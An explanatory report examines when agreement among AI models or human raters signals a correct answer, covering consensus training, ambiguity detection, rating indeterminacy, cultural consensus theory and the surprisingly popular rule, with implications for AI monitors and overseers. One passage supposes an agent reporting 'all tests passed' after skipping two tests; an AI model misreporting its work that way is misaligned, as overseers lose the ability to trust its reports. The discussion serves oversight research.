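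*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why such methods often work. It treats the pretrained model as a starting expectation about the data, and coherent labels as those that fit this expectation best. Choosing these labels helps on factual questions if the training text mostly reflects the facts. On a question without a right answer, the labels that fit best may only reflect the most familiar opinion.

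Even on factual questions, a method can pick up opinion instead of truth if the opinion stands out more. Canavan and colleagues also tested whether their methods, including one similar to Internal Coherence Maximization that needs less compute, could tell which political statements were factually correct. Nearly all of the methods sorted the statements more by political leaning than by correctness.

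### One answer in eight languages

A model may name Shakespeare when a British user asks in English about literature, but Cervantes when the same user asks the same question in Spanish. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, trained models to stop doing this.

In one study, researchers asked three models multiple-choice questions about everyday life, in eight languages and without mentioning a country. If a model gave one answer more often than any other, and in at least two languages, they trained it to prefer that answer in all eight. Chance-corrected agreement between the languages rose by 0.07 to 0.10 in the three models, for example from 0.31 to 0.41 in the smallest.

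Resck and colleagues recommend training models to give a single answer only when an explicit identity determines which culture's answer the user expects. They accept that adapting the answer to the language is often appropriate otherwise, and warn that the training could suppress legitimate cultural variation. But the gain of 0.07 to 0.10 comes from tests that state no identity, where a Spanish speaker and a Korean speaker might reasonably want different answers about breakfast.

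A model can give the same answer in every language and still ignore the user's nationality, for instance by always giving a Mexican user the American answer. The researchers therefore measured how often answers matched the stated nationality. Training changed this rate by at most 2.5 points for two models, but lowered it from 49.9% to 43.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. It also lowered that model's score by 7.8 points on a test of knowledge about the countries covered in training. A softer version of the consensus rule recovered most of both losses.

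The consensus answers favoured the United States somewhat more than the models' original answers had. After training, though, no country's share of the answers had changed by more than 1.2 points, so the method didn't simply shift the models' answers towards the United States.

### Conventions among groups of models

Models can also come to agree without further training if they interact and can remember what happened. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) had groups of 16 agents play a naming game. All the agents ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, and each was connected to three others. In each round, two connected agents each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents could see only their last two, five or ten interactions.

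In 2,000 trials without memory, the model chose all ten letters about equally often, so any later agreement had to come from the interactions. The agents mostly behaved as if they were predicting their partner's next choice from recent choices. In an earlier experiment, Ashery and colleagues found that groups of models develop shared conventions when any two members can meet.

Across 432 runs, how the group was connected affected whether it settled on one letter. More centralised networks tended to keep several competing letters, each common in a different part of the network. A longer memory made these networks settle into this divided state faster, but it made decentralised networks settle more slowly.

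A letter that the whole group adopts is close to a convention in Lewis's sense, since another letter would have worked just as well. An overseer who saw only the final round might find all 16 agents choosing "Q", but would know that the letter was arbitrary. Agents that work together on a long project could settle in the same way on which sources to trust or what counts as a serious error, and their later agreement on these matters might only reflect who talked to whom.

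### The effect on a mixed set of questions

Suppose an overseer asks two models 1,000 questions and accepts every answer they agree on. The overseer doesn't know that 700 of the questions are factual and the other 300 have no unique right answer. The models agree on 60% of the factual questions and 90% of the others (rates invented for illustration).

| | Factual questions | Questions without a unique right answer | Total |
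|---|---|---|---|
| Asked | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Models agree | 420 | 270 | 690 |
| Models disagree | 280 | 30 | 310 |

Of the 690 accepted answers, 270 (39%) were to questions with no fact to confirm, although such questions made up only 30% of the set. If the agreed answer to a factual question is right 96% of the time, as in the first worked example with two models, about 403 of the accepted answers are correct statements of fact. An overseer who applied the 96% to all 690 would expect about 662 to be correct.

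A stricter test can make this worse. Suppose the overseer also requires a third model to agree, and it agrees with 315 of the 420 factual answers and 255 of the 270 answers to open questions. The overseer now accepts 570 answers, and 45% of them are to questions with no fact to confirm. The extra model removes some factual errors but very few of the popular answers to open questions.

If the overseer then rewards the two original models for agreeing, the easiest way to increase agreement may have nothing to do with facts. Suppose training raises their agreement on the 300 questions from 90% to 100% and teaches them nothing else. Their overall match rate rises from 69% to 72%, which would look like progress.

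### Minority answers and useful conventions

*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that majority voting discards every answer except the most common one, however good the others are. In the block task, users would lose access to most valid structures. That could matter to a scientist who needs to consider every explanation that fits the data.

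Majority-vote training can also hide from an overseer that a question is disputed. Suppose a model calls someone's behaviour in a family quarrel acceptable in 55% of its answers and wrong in 45%. Anyone who samples it several times can see that the case may be disputed. After the training, the model would probably give one verdict nearly every time. Agreement would also become weaker evidence on factual questions, because training would have produced matching answers whether or not they were true.

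Still, users sometimes need the same answer every time, even if another would have been just as good. A hospital that writes dates in three formats will eventually misread one, even though all three are equally correct. Two employees with identical expense claims should get the same decision, even if the rules could reasonably be read either way. The British user could fairly complain if the recommended author changes with the language of the question.

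These are good reasons for adopting a convention, but not for letting a majority vote choose it. A vote among models trained mostly on American text might give a British hospital dates with the month first. The hospital can get the same consistency by choosing a format and telling the models to use it, which leaves their other answers as varied as before. The format is then on record as the hospital's choice, so nobody has to wonder whether the models' agreement on it means anything.

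## Testing whether a question has one right answer

In the mixed set of 1,000 questions, the overseer made mistakes on the 300 that had no unique right answer. An overseer who could identify those questions could still use the models' answers to them, but wouldn't treat agreement as evidence that an answer is right. The overseer should sort the questions before anyone looks at the answers, because matching answers can make it seem that a question has one right answer when it doesn't.

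An overseer can write down what would settle a question, spell out its possible readings and ask again, or find out whether people disagree about it. Each test misses some cases that another would catch.

### Resolution conditions

Forecasting contests need rules, written in advance, for deciding whether an event has happened. An overseer can try to write such a rule, called a resolution condition, for any question by naming the observation, proof or record that would settle it. A receipt would settle "How many oranges did you buy?", and a proof settles whether there are infinitely many prime numbers. "Which side of the road is the right one to drive on?" has no resolution condition until someone names a country. "Name a tree" has none, because no record could show that "oak" is a better answer than "maple".

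A question can have one right answer even if the record that would settle it doesn't exist. A recording of everything Caesar said on the day he died would settle how many words he spoke that day, although nobody made one.

Some resolution conditions only restate the question. One example is "Eating meat is wrong if a sound moral argument shows that it is", because people who disagree about meat will also disagree about which arguments are sound. The overseer should therefore also ask whether two fully informed people could still give different answers without either making a mistake, which is close to Wright's test of objectivity.

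"Fully informed" has to mean knowing all the relevant facts, not just the available evidence. A fully informed person would have seen the receipt for the oranges and watched a living *Stegosaurus* use its plates.

This test is often inconclusive on moral questions, because realists and expressivists disagree about whether one of the two people must be mistaken. An overseer who can't settle that dispute should record the question as disputed, which is more useful than insisting that it does or doesn't have one right answer.

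A condition that is easy to apply can also replace the original question with a different one. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) recount how UCLA researchers who wanted to classify television programmes by violence concentrated on getting their labellers to agree. The labellers did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. An overseer could likewise define "well-written code" as code that passes an automatic style checker. Models would then agree more often about whether code passes the checker, which is a different question from whether it is well written.

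*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* points out that an instruction can also lack a single correct response because it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype". Making the concept precise requires choosing a definition, and the overseer should record that choice so that nobody later mistakes it for a finding.

### Clarifying the question and asking again

The answer to "Is a tomato a fruit?" is yes in the botanical sense and usually no in the culinary sense. Suppose a model says "yes" 98% of the time when the question specifies botany and 5% of the time when it specifies cooking (invented figures). If both readings are equally likely, the model says "yes" 51.5% of the time overall, which could look like guessing even though its answers are consistent within each reading.

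Entropy measures this uncertainty. If a model answers "yes" with probability p, the entropy in bits is

−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

It is 0 when the model always gives the same answer and 1 when "yes" and "no" are equally likely. The total splits into two parts:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty within each reading + uncertainty due to the choice of reading

In symbols, with A for the answer and R for the reading, this is H(A) = H(A | R) + I(A; R). The last term, mutual information, measures how much knowing the reading helps predict the answer.

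| | Share of "yes" | Uncertainty in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Botanical reading | 98% | 0.14 |
| Culinary reading | 5% | 0.29 |
| Average of the two uncertainties | | 0.21 |
| Both readings pooled | 51.5% | 1.00 |

The choice of reading accounts for 1.00 − 0.21 = 0.79 bits, so most of the uncertainty is due to the question. A model that said "yes" half the time under each reading would also have 1 bit of total uncertainty, but none of it would come from the choice of reading.

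*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this split to test whether a question is ambiguous. One model writes several clarifications of the question. For "Who is the president of this country?", one might be that "this country" refers to the US. Another model then answers each clarified version several times. The question's ambiguity score is the uncertainty due to the choice of clarification.

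They measured success by the chance that a random ambiguous question would score higher than a random unambiguous one, so guessing would achieve 50%. On the Google queries that Min and colleagues collected, the method reached 72% with clarifications written by GPT-4, while the older methods they tried reached about 55%. With clarifications written by people for the same queries, it reached 90%. The calculation therefore worked fairly well, and finding the readings was harder. GPT-3.5, which is now very old, answered the questions.

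A later paper, *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), sorted a model's uncertain answers by whether the uncertainty seemed to come from an ambiguous question, missing knowledge or both. Clarifying the question reduced uncertainty most when the apparent cause was ambiguity. It also reduced uncertainty a little when the apparent cause was missing knowledge, because a clarification can contain useful information. A small drop in uncertainty after clarification is therefore weak evidence that a question was ambiguous.

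Clarifying a question doesn't settle disputes about values. An overseer can replace "Is it wrong to eat meat?" with separate questions about factory farming, hunting and animals that died naturally. This removes some confusion, but people who understand "Is it wrong to eat meat from a factory farm?" in the same way still disagree about the answer.

The method can also misclassify open choices. Hou and colleagues treat the uncertainty that remains after clarification as a rough sign of gaps in the model's knowledge, assuming that ambiguity is the only other source. That assumption fails for "Name a tree that grows in England". A model that names ten different trees is uncertain in the mathematical sense, but its knowledge of England's trees may be complete. If it nearly always answers "oak", both parts of the uncertainty are small, and the request looks like an easy factual question.

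### Readings that the models miss

Suppose that every model answers the tomato question as one about botany. Each answers "yes" 98% of the time, so its total uncertainty is only 0.14 bits, and two models match 96% of the time. If the model that writes the clarifications also writes only botanical versions, such as "Do botanists class tomatoes as fruits?", the uncertainty due to the choice of reading will be 0, although the question is as ambiguous as before.

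A partial bias has a similar effect. If nine in ten clarifications are botanical, the uncertainty due to the choice of reading falls from 0.79 to 0.35 bits.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, argue that asking a model to rephrase a question invites this problem, because the model has to interpret the question before rephrasing it. They instead change questions by fixed rules that ignore meaning. The rules swap a word for a dictionary synonym, turn "When" into "At what time", or put "Hey so" in front. If a model's answers vary a lot across these versions, the question is probably ambiguous.

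On the same scale as before, the two versions of their method scored between 50% and 79%, depending on the model and the set of questions. When a model paraphrased questions about photographs instead, the score fell from 71% to 64%, and the answers varied less than they did without any rewording. This shows a danger of paraphrasing, but it doesn't directly test Hou and colleagues' method, which prompts for several different readings.

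In one test, the method still missed 164 of 540 ambiguous questions about photographs. Nearly all of the missed questions didn't make clear which object they were about, and the model often seemed to answer about the most noticeable one. The method also flagged 46 of the 180 clear questions as ambiguous. Almost half of these were counting questions, so the model's answers probably varied because it couldn't count well.

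A model can also miss a reading because it lacks the relevant facts. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. World ambiguity is the paper's term for the full range of correct answers to a question, and model ambiguity is its term for the part within a given model's knowledge. Even the strongest model tested had learned far fewer answers than the questions allowed.

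The method, CircleClar, prompts a model several times to list all plausible answers. For each answer, the model writes a clarified question that should lead to it, then answers that question afresh. The answer stays on the list if the model reliably reaches it again. "Scarlett Johansson" should stay, because the model can write a question about the 2016 film and answer it correctly.

Tang and colleagues scored the lists by F1, which combines the share of listed answers that belong there with the share of the model's known answers that were listed. On 100 carefully checked questions, CircleClar scored 74 with GPT-5.4-mini, and an adapted version of Hou and colleagues' method scored 64. With the stronger GPT-5.5, CircleClar scored 69 and the adapted method scored 78. The older method is therefore still competitive, although Tang and colleagues tuned its cut-off separately for each model and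 set of questions.

These scores count only answers the model can produce, so a high score doesn't mean it has found every reading. Tang and colleagues suggest that a model should answer directly if it can produce only one valid answer. This is sensible because the model has no other answer to give, but it is risky for the overseer. Two models that have information about only the 2016 film will both answer Scarlett Johansson, and their agreement won't show that the user may have meant the other film. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a model that confidently repeats a factual error can also pass the check.

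Lee and colleagues also try to identify open choices by testing whether a question's answers contradict one another. Their system, ARCHIVE, generates up to ten different answers and has another model compare them in pairs. If many pairs conflict, the question is probably ambiguous. If only one answer conflicts with the rest, that answer is probably a mistake. Answers that differ without conflicting, such as tips for organising a desk, suggest an open choice.

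ARCHIVE was given a relevant passage where one was available. Its F1 was about 95 for open questions like the one about the desk, but 66 for questions like the one about the capital of Georgia, where spotting the ambiguity takes knowledge. An overseer who can't check the answers will probably have the most trouble with the second kind. The labels follow Lee and colleagues' definition of ambiguity, so the scores measure how well the system applies that definition, not whether it is the best one.

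### Careless labels and real differences of judgement

Researchers often have several people label the same item and keep the most common label. This makes sense if the minority made mistakes, but not if the item has several defensible labels.

Kraus and Kroll say that how researchers should treat disagreement among labellers depends on the task. Counting how often the name "Susan" appears in a document has one right answer, so disagreement is noise that researchers should remove. People can reasonably disagree about what an unclear picture shows, even with good instructions. Whether a remark is sexist depends partly on the labellers' own experiences and beliefs, so researchers should keep the whole spread of answers. *Responsible Language Model Design for Complex Populations* (Fleisig, 2026) likewise treats users' disagreements as information for training and evaluating models.

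Kraus and Kroll recommend running a small pilot study and looking at each disagreement to tell which case applies. The task may have a design fault, or the wording may be unclear, as in the example of John and Anna. If clearer instructions don't help, the labellers may be relying on personal judgement.

An overseer can also have the same people label an item twice. Suppose that 70 of 100 people call a remark acceptable and 30 call it offensive. If everyone really thinks it acceptable but clicks the wrong button 30% of the time, only 58% will repeat their first label. If the two groups instead hold firm and opposite views, nearly everyone will repeat it. Repetition doesn't rule out every error, since someone who misunderstands the instructions may make the same mistake both times.

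Kraus and Kroll expect real differences of judgement to follow differences in the labellers' backgrounds, such as where they live. Factual errors can follow the same pattern, because people in one country may have learned the same false story about a war. People also disagree firmly about plain facts, such as whether astronauts landed on the Moon. Lasting disagreement is therefore a reason to examine a question more closely, but it doesn't prove the question lacks a right answer.

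Agreement among people doesn't prove that a question has one right answer. People in Japan agree about which side of the road to drive on because they share a convention.

### When several ratings are defensible

Sometimes a single person thinks more than one label would be reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Models that grade other models' answers are often chosen by how often they match human raters, and the researchers studied how rating indeterminacy affects this practice.

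Most rating tasks make people choose one label, so an even split doesn't show whether people disagree or would each accept either label. Suppose 100 people rate two comments as toxic or not toxic. For the first comment, half are sure it is toxic and half are sure it isn't, so the result is 50–50. For the second, all 100 think either label would be reasonable and choose at random, which also gives about 50–50.

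Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how people choose, nobody can recover this difference from raters' single choices unless the instructions cover every case. A task could cover every case with a "maybe" option and an instruction to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues prefer to ask each rater for every label the rater finds reasonable, which they call a response set.

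The models' ranking depended on the method used. An early version of the study compared eight models as judges of toxicity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh when measured against people's single choices, but Mistral Small ranked first when measured against response sets. In the final version, which covered nine models and 11 rating tasks, judges chosen by the usual method could give results up to 31% worse than judges chosen by response sets.

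An overseer can test whether a question has one right answer by asking several people, or several models, for every answer they would accept. If two models both rate a comment "toxic" but would also have accepted "not toxic", their agreement is much less informative than it looked. The person using the ratings can then decide how to handle borderline comments. For example, a moderator of a children's forum might remove any comment that could reasonably be read as toxic.

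Response sets from models need some caution because developers train many models to present several sides of contested questions. A model may list an answer because of this training rather than because the answer is defensible.

### Verdicts between true and false

Even fact-checking can involve questions without clear-cut answers. Lenz Research's *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tested five leading models with web access on 997 recent claims that users had submitted to a fact-checking service. The models were Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research. They had to rate each claim "True", "Mostly True", "Mixed", "Mostly False" or "False".

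All five models gave the same rating to only 37% of the claims. The table covers claims on which at least three models agreed and gives the share on which all five did.

| Majority verdict | Claims | All five models agreed |
|---|---|---|
| True | 502 | 54% |
| Mostly True | 129 | 5% |
| Mixed | 30 | 7% |
| Mostly False | 76 | 11% |
| False | 148 | 51% |

Lenz Research suggests that plainly true or false claims may be easier to judge, or that the models may draw the lines between ratings in different places. The scale probably contributes too, because a model that narrowly disagrees with "Mixed" can choose a rating on either side of it, while "True" is at the end of the scale.

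According to the study, exactly one of the five ratings is correct, or most nearly correct, for each claim, so at least one model must have been wrong on the 63% of claims where the models differed. This unique-answer premise is doubtful here because the instructions define "Mostly True" as largely accurate "with minor caveats or omissions", and two fully informed people could disagree about whether an omission is minor.

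In nearly two-thirds of the disagreements, all the ratings fell within two neighbouring categories, so many of them may not involve a factual error. But on 23% of all claims, at least two models' ratings were two or more categories apart, which is harder to explain by the claim being borderline. On 3%, one model's rating was "True" and another's was "False".

Nobody had labelled these claims by hand, so the study can't show which disagreements were errors. Human labels wouldn't settle every case either, since people who labelled another collection of real claims had a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.62, according to Lenz Research. An overseer could learn more by splitting each "Mostly True" claim into its separate statements. Models may well agree on whether each statement is true and disagree only about how much the false one matters.

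### Asking a model to sort the questions

An overseer with thousands of questions will want a model to sort them. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models can often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but otherwise don't mention the ambiguity. Giving them retrieved documents made them less likely to ask what the user meant, whether or not the question was ambiguous. The overseer therefore has to ask the model explicitly whether a question is ambiguous.

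Even then, the reply may be little better than a guess. When Chen and colleagues asked fairly small open models whether questions were ambiguous, average scores ranged from 49% to 58%, where guessing would score 50%. Larger models may do better.

Another problem with sorting factual questions from normative ones is that people have conventions about which questions count as "subjective". School exercises often teach children to treat words like "should" and "best" as signs of an opinion. A model that learned this habit would call "Which train should I take to arrive by noon?" subjective, and might call "Is Pluto a planet?" factual because textbooks give an answer. Developers' rules about contested topics could also affect how a model sorts questions. Five models might therefore all call a question subjective only because they learned the same convention.

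Asking the model what would settle a question is better than asking it for a label such as "subjective," because the label gives the overseer nothing to check. If the model answers "the timetable would settle this," the overseer can check whether it does.

The same approach helps with questions about AI systems. Suppose an AI agent reports "all tests passed" after skipping two tests it couldn't run, and two monitoring models both call the report deceptive. The agent's log would show whether it skipped the tests. But "deceptive" could mean that the report would mislead a reader, or that the agent wrote it in order to mislead. The second meaning depends on the agent's goals, which the log may not show. Engineers who have read the log may also disagree about whether leaving out two minor tests is serious. The overseer should ask the monitors these questions separately, because their agreement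 on "deceptive" doesn't show which one they answered.

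## Testing what explains an agreement

An overseer can't always sort the questions in advance. For example, two monitoring models may already have called an agent's report deceptive before anyone asked what would settle the question. The overseer can still find out what their agreement depends on by changing one thing at a time and asking the models again.

Models may agree because they know a fact or because they share an error. From the 1920s until the 1950s, biology textbooks listed 48 human chromosomes instead of 46, and models trained only on those textbooks would all answer 48. Models may also agree because they follow a convention, such as driving on the left. A shared habit, such as answering "oak", isn't a convention in Lewis's sense, but most of these changes affect it in a similar way.

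### What each explanation predicts

| What the overseer changes | Known fact | Shared error | Convention or habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording, with the same meaning | Same answer | Usually the same, unless the wording invited the error | Conventions hold, but habits may shift |
| Language | Same answer, if the model knows it in both languages | Same wherever the error has spread | Follows the speakers' custom |
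| Persona the model adopts | Same answer | Same answer | Follows the persona's community |
| Evidence in the prompt | Withstands weak evidence against it | Gives way to good evidence | Changes only on news of what people do or want |
| Text the models learned from | Same answer, if both texts cover the subject | Same only if both texts contain the error | Same only if both communities share the custom |
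| Earlier or later models | Agreement grows as models learn the fact | Agreement fades as models improve | Changes with the custom or the training, whatever the models' ability |

A change in the answer is more informative than a lack of change. If models answer "left" when playing Japanese drivers and "right" when playing American ones, their answer depends on the community. If the answer stays the same for every community, it may be correct, or it may be an error that has spread everywhere.

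Each test can mislead an overseer who applies it carelessly. A model playing a believer in a flat Earth will say that the Earth is flat, but this doesn't show that the Earth's shape is a matter of convention. The personas should therefore differ in where they live or what they do, not in whether they accept the answer. Some models also change their answer after any objection from a user, so an overseer who adds evidence should try a bad argument as well as a good one and see whether the models can tell them apart.

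Clearer wording can increase agreement without making the answers better. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) had five models grade summaries, medical answers and dialogue, with and without clarified instructions. The clarified instructions made the models agree more with one another, but not more with human judges.

The language test needs a comparison, because a model may know less in some languages. *MAKIEval* (2025) measured how much the cultural items a model names, such as dishes, overlap across prompt languages. Even the larger models scored only about 0.2. The foods ChatGPT named overlapped more between European languages, and between Japanese and Korean, as one would expect if its answers followed regional writing. An overseer could also ask for the chemical elements in the same languages. If those lists matched, poor language skills would be a less likely explanation for the differences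 in dishes.

Models with different names may have learned from much the same text. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), four models looked for the step at which an AI agent's work went wrong. The two versions of GPT-6 agreed with each other far more often than either did with GPT-5.5 or o3. The GPT-6 pair tended to choose an early step, while the others chose later ones or found no mistake. The paper treats the four as two lineages with different biases, and warns that agreement overstates reliability unless it holds across lineages. Part of the gap in agreement was noise, since GPT-5.5 and o3 often changed their answers when asked again. All four models also came from OpenAI, so even agreement across the two lineages would be weak evidence of reliability.

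An overseer also can't count on errors fading in later models, since Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. An accepted answer can change over time either because people corrected an error or because they changed a convention. Textbooks moved from 48 human chromosomes to 46 because biologists counted again, but Pluto stopped being a planet because astronomers voted on a new definition.

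### Recovering an answer key from agreement

Anthropologists have a problem much like the overseer's. One who asks people in a town which diseases are contagious may not know the local answers in advance, or which people know them best. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, showed how to estimate both from agreement alone. Their method, cultural consensus theory, rests on three assumptions:

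- Each question has one correct answer that applies to everyone in the group.
- People answer independently, so their answers are alike only because they know the same key.
- Each person has a fixed competence, meaning the probability of knowing the answer to any of the questions.

The method starts by counting how often each pair of people give the same answer. Two people match if both know the answer, if one knows it and the other guesses it, or if both guess alike. If their competences are D₁ and D₂ and each question has L options, the match rate M should be

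M = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂) / L

Rearranging this removes the effect of guessing:

D₁D₂ = (L × M − 1) / (L − 1)

For example, two students in the paper gave the same answer to 34 of 40 true-or-false questions, or 85%. The product of their competences is therefore about 0.70.

One pair isn't enough to work out each person's competence from that product. But three people form three pairs, and larger groups have more pairs than people. Factor analysis, a statistical technique, finds the competences that come closest to reproducing all the products at once.

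The next step is to check whether a single factor, competence, explains the pattern. Competence should account for several times as much of the variation as the next factor, and nobody should have negative competence. If the data fail this check, the group may not share an answer key.

Finally, the method recovers the answer key by a weighted vote. On true-or-false questions, the vote of a person with competence D has the weight ln[(1 + D) / (1 − D)]. This is 2.94 for a competence of 0.9 and 1.10 for a competence of 0.5, so one person at 0.9 outvotes two at 0.5.

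Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who answered 40 general-knowledge questions. The estimated competences correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the real answer key, and the method recovered 39 of the 40 answers. It failed on a statement that Burton was the star of *Spartacus*, which most students thought was true. The star was Kirk Douglas. With only four students, two strong and two weak, the method still recovered 37 answers.

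Romney and colleagues also used it on questions without an answer key, which people in a Guatemalan town had answered about 27 diseases. For contagion, the first factor explained 69% of the variation and the next only 8%. For whether a disease needed "hot" or "cold" medicines, a distinction that many writers had taken for a shared belief in Latin America, the first factor explained 23% and the next 20%, and 11 of the 23 people had negative values. Romney and colleagues found that the other 12 didn't share a key of their own.

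The method can show that a group has no common answer, which majority voting can't. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) extends it to groups with several answer keys. This version would suit an overseer who suspects that models from different developers follow different customs.

### A shared key that isn't true

Suppose four models judge 200 statements as true or false, with these invented results.

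| Pair | Matches out of 200 | Product of competences |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 172 | 0.72 |
| A and C | 163 | 0.63 |
| A and D | 154 | 0.54 |
| B and C | 156 | 0.56 |
| B and D | 148 | 0.48 |
| C and D | 142 | 0.42 |

Competences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 fit all six products exactly. If every "true" in the four models' answers became "false" and every "false" became "true", the models would still agree on the same questions. The competences and the fit would stay the same, but the recovered key would give the opposite answer to every question. The two keys can't both be true, and the fit gives no reason to prefer either.

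The statements might also take the form "Oak is a better tree to name than maple". If the models had similar preferences among trees, the method could fit just as well, and it would rate the model with the most typical preferences as the most competent.

The Guatemalan data contain a real example. Romney and colleagues report that the method classified every disease with more than 99.99% confidence. Seventeen of the 24 people had said that polio isn't contagious, so the recovered key almost certainly lists polio as not contagious, although it is. The key was probably a good account of what people in the town believed, which is what an anthropologist wants to know, but a doctor shouldn't have relied on it.

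Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied the theory to ten language models, most of them open-weight and now old. They asked the models to answer an international survey of values as people from ten countries would. They then derived one answer key from the models' answers and another from real people's, and compared how strongly each group agreed on its own key.

On corruption, the two keys matched on more than 80% of questions on average, but the models agreed more strongly than people did. On science and technology, the models again agreed more strongly than people did, but the keys matched on fewer than half of the questions, so the models' shared answers about what people in these countries think were often wrong. On happiness, the models agreed less than people did.

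Pothugunta and Lalor warn that a high competence score means closeness to the majority, not better knowledge. The assumption that respondents answer independently is also doubtful for their data. The analysis counts each model as six respondents, one for each prompt it answered under, and five of the ten models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. Both choices could make agreement look stronger than it would among unrelated models.

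A related calculation has done well on factual judgements. In Nordfors (2026), *The Metanym Game*, twelve models write descriptions that stay true of a second subject when the keywords are swapped. For example, the same description might fit bacteria finding food and climbers finding a summit. The models then rate one another's descriptions for accuracy, and the pattern of agreement gives each judge a competence score. The models' overall scores correlated at 0.98 with their scores on GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science test.

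That correlation isn't a clean test of the calculation, because the overall scores also include ratings for qualities such as beauty. Nordfors doesn't estimate competence from agreement on these, since "on taste, agreement is shared convention". For those qualities, the study measures only whether a judge's ratings stay consistent when the reference score changes.

### Asking what others will say

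Dražen Prelec, a researcher at MIT, proposed a different use of agreement in 2004. His Bayesian truth serum pays people for honest answers that nobody can check. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each possible answer. The answer then earns

log₂(actual share of the answer / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. People also earn more for accurate predictions. Unlike a reward for matching, this formula pays for giving an answer that turns out more common than people expected.

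Honesty is rewarded because people's own opinions affect what they expect of others. Suppose everyone starts out thinking it equally likely that 70% or 30% of people like sardines. Those who like sardines take their own taste as evidence for 70%, so on average they predict 58%, while those who dislike them predict 42%.

If the figure is 70%, the answer "tasty" earns 0.41 and "not tasty" loses 0.63. If it is 30%, the two payments swap. A person who likes sardines thinks the higher figure is 70% likely, so they expect to gain 0.10 by answering honestly and lose 0.31 by lying.

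The calculation assumes a large group of people who answer honestly, start from the same expectations and update them correctly. It works whether or not there is a fact about whether sardines are tasty. The method can therefore reward a sincere opinion about anything, so a successful payment scheme is no evidence that the question has a right answer.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) trains a language model not to tell users what they want to hear, using Prelec's score on groups of 64 responses. Even if such training removes flattery completely, the model's answers can still reflect a shared error or a habit.

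Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, went further and used people's predictions of others' answers to look for the truth. Their rule chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted. When they asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people said yes and expected nearly everyone to agree. The minority who said no, probably because they knew the capital is Harrisburg, expected to be outnumbered. "No" was therefore more popular than predicted, and it was correct.

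They explain this with two possible worlds. In the actual world, Philadelphia isn't the capital, and 60% of people say it is. In the other, it is the capital, and 90% would say so. People know both percentages but not which world they are in, so they predict something between 60% and 90%. The actual figure of 60% is lower than they predict, which shows that they are in the world where Philadelphia isn't the capital.

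The rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It did best on state capitals, with 48% fewer errors, compared with 14% fewer on general knowledge.

All these questions had right answers. The theory assumes this, because each possible world corresponds to a possible answer and exactly one world is actual. In the sardine example, the possible worlds differ only in how many people like sardines. If 70% do, people predict on average that about 53% do, and the rule selects "tasty". This shows that more people like sardines than predicted, not that those who dislike them are mistaken.

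Prelec and colleagues suggest using the rule for panel decisions about artistic merit. In their art study, they also asked people whether they liked each work and how many others would, but they left those answers out of the paper. The rule could have turned those answers into a verdict on each work. Someone who already believes that artistic merit is a matter of fact might have reason to trust these verdicts, but the rule does not support that belief.

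The rule's results with people don't automatically apply to language models either. In the study that gave models random strings, an answer's surprising popularity reflected the models' consensus rather than its correctness.

### When agreement is a usable proxy for accuracy

Ding found the weak link between agreement and accuracy in an unusually large set of 265,000 answers. Fifty-three people on a graduate computing course collected them from three sizes of GPT-4.1, with 50 answers per question in each run. The questions came from GPQA-Diamond, which has four options per question, and the AIME mathematics competition, where an answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999.

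The correlation between how often a model agreed with itself and whether its most common answer was correct ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. For the middle-sized model, it was 0.52 to 0.59 on the mathematics questions and 0.26 to 0.38 on the science questions. This difference fits the argument from scattered errors, because the mathematics questions have far more possible wrong answers, but the difference in subject could also explain it.

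Agreement was least useful for the largest model. On the science questions, it agreed with itself more than the middle-sized model did, but it was slightly less accurate, and the correlation between its agreement and its accuracy was 0.20, compared with 0.35. Three Claude models showed a similar pattern in a smaller test. Opus 4.7 was the most consistent, but Sonnet 4.6 was more accurate and its agreement was a better guide to whether its answers were correct.

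Ding also changed the order of the answer options, a wording test like those in the table. On 48 science questions, the middle-sized model's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%. Its most common answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of the questions, compared with 56% for the largest model. Both models also tended to avoid option D, whatever it contained, so some of their apparent confidence reflected a preference for an option's position.

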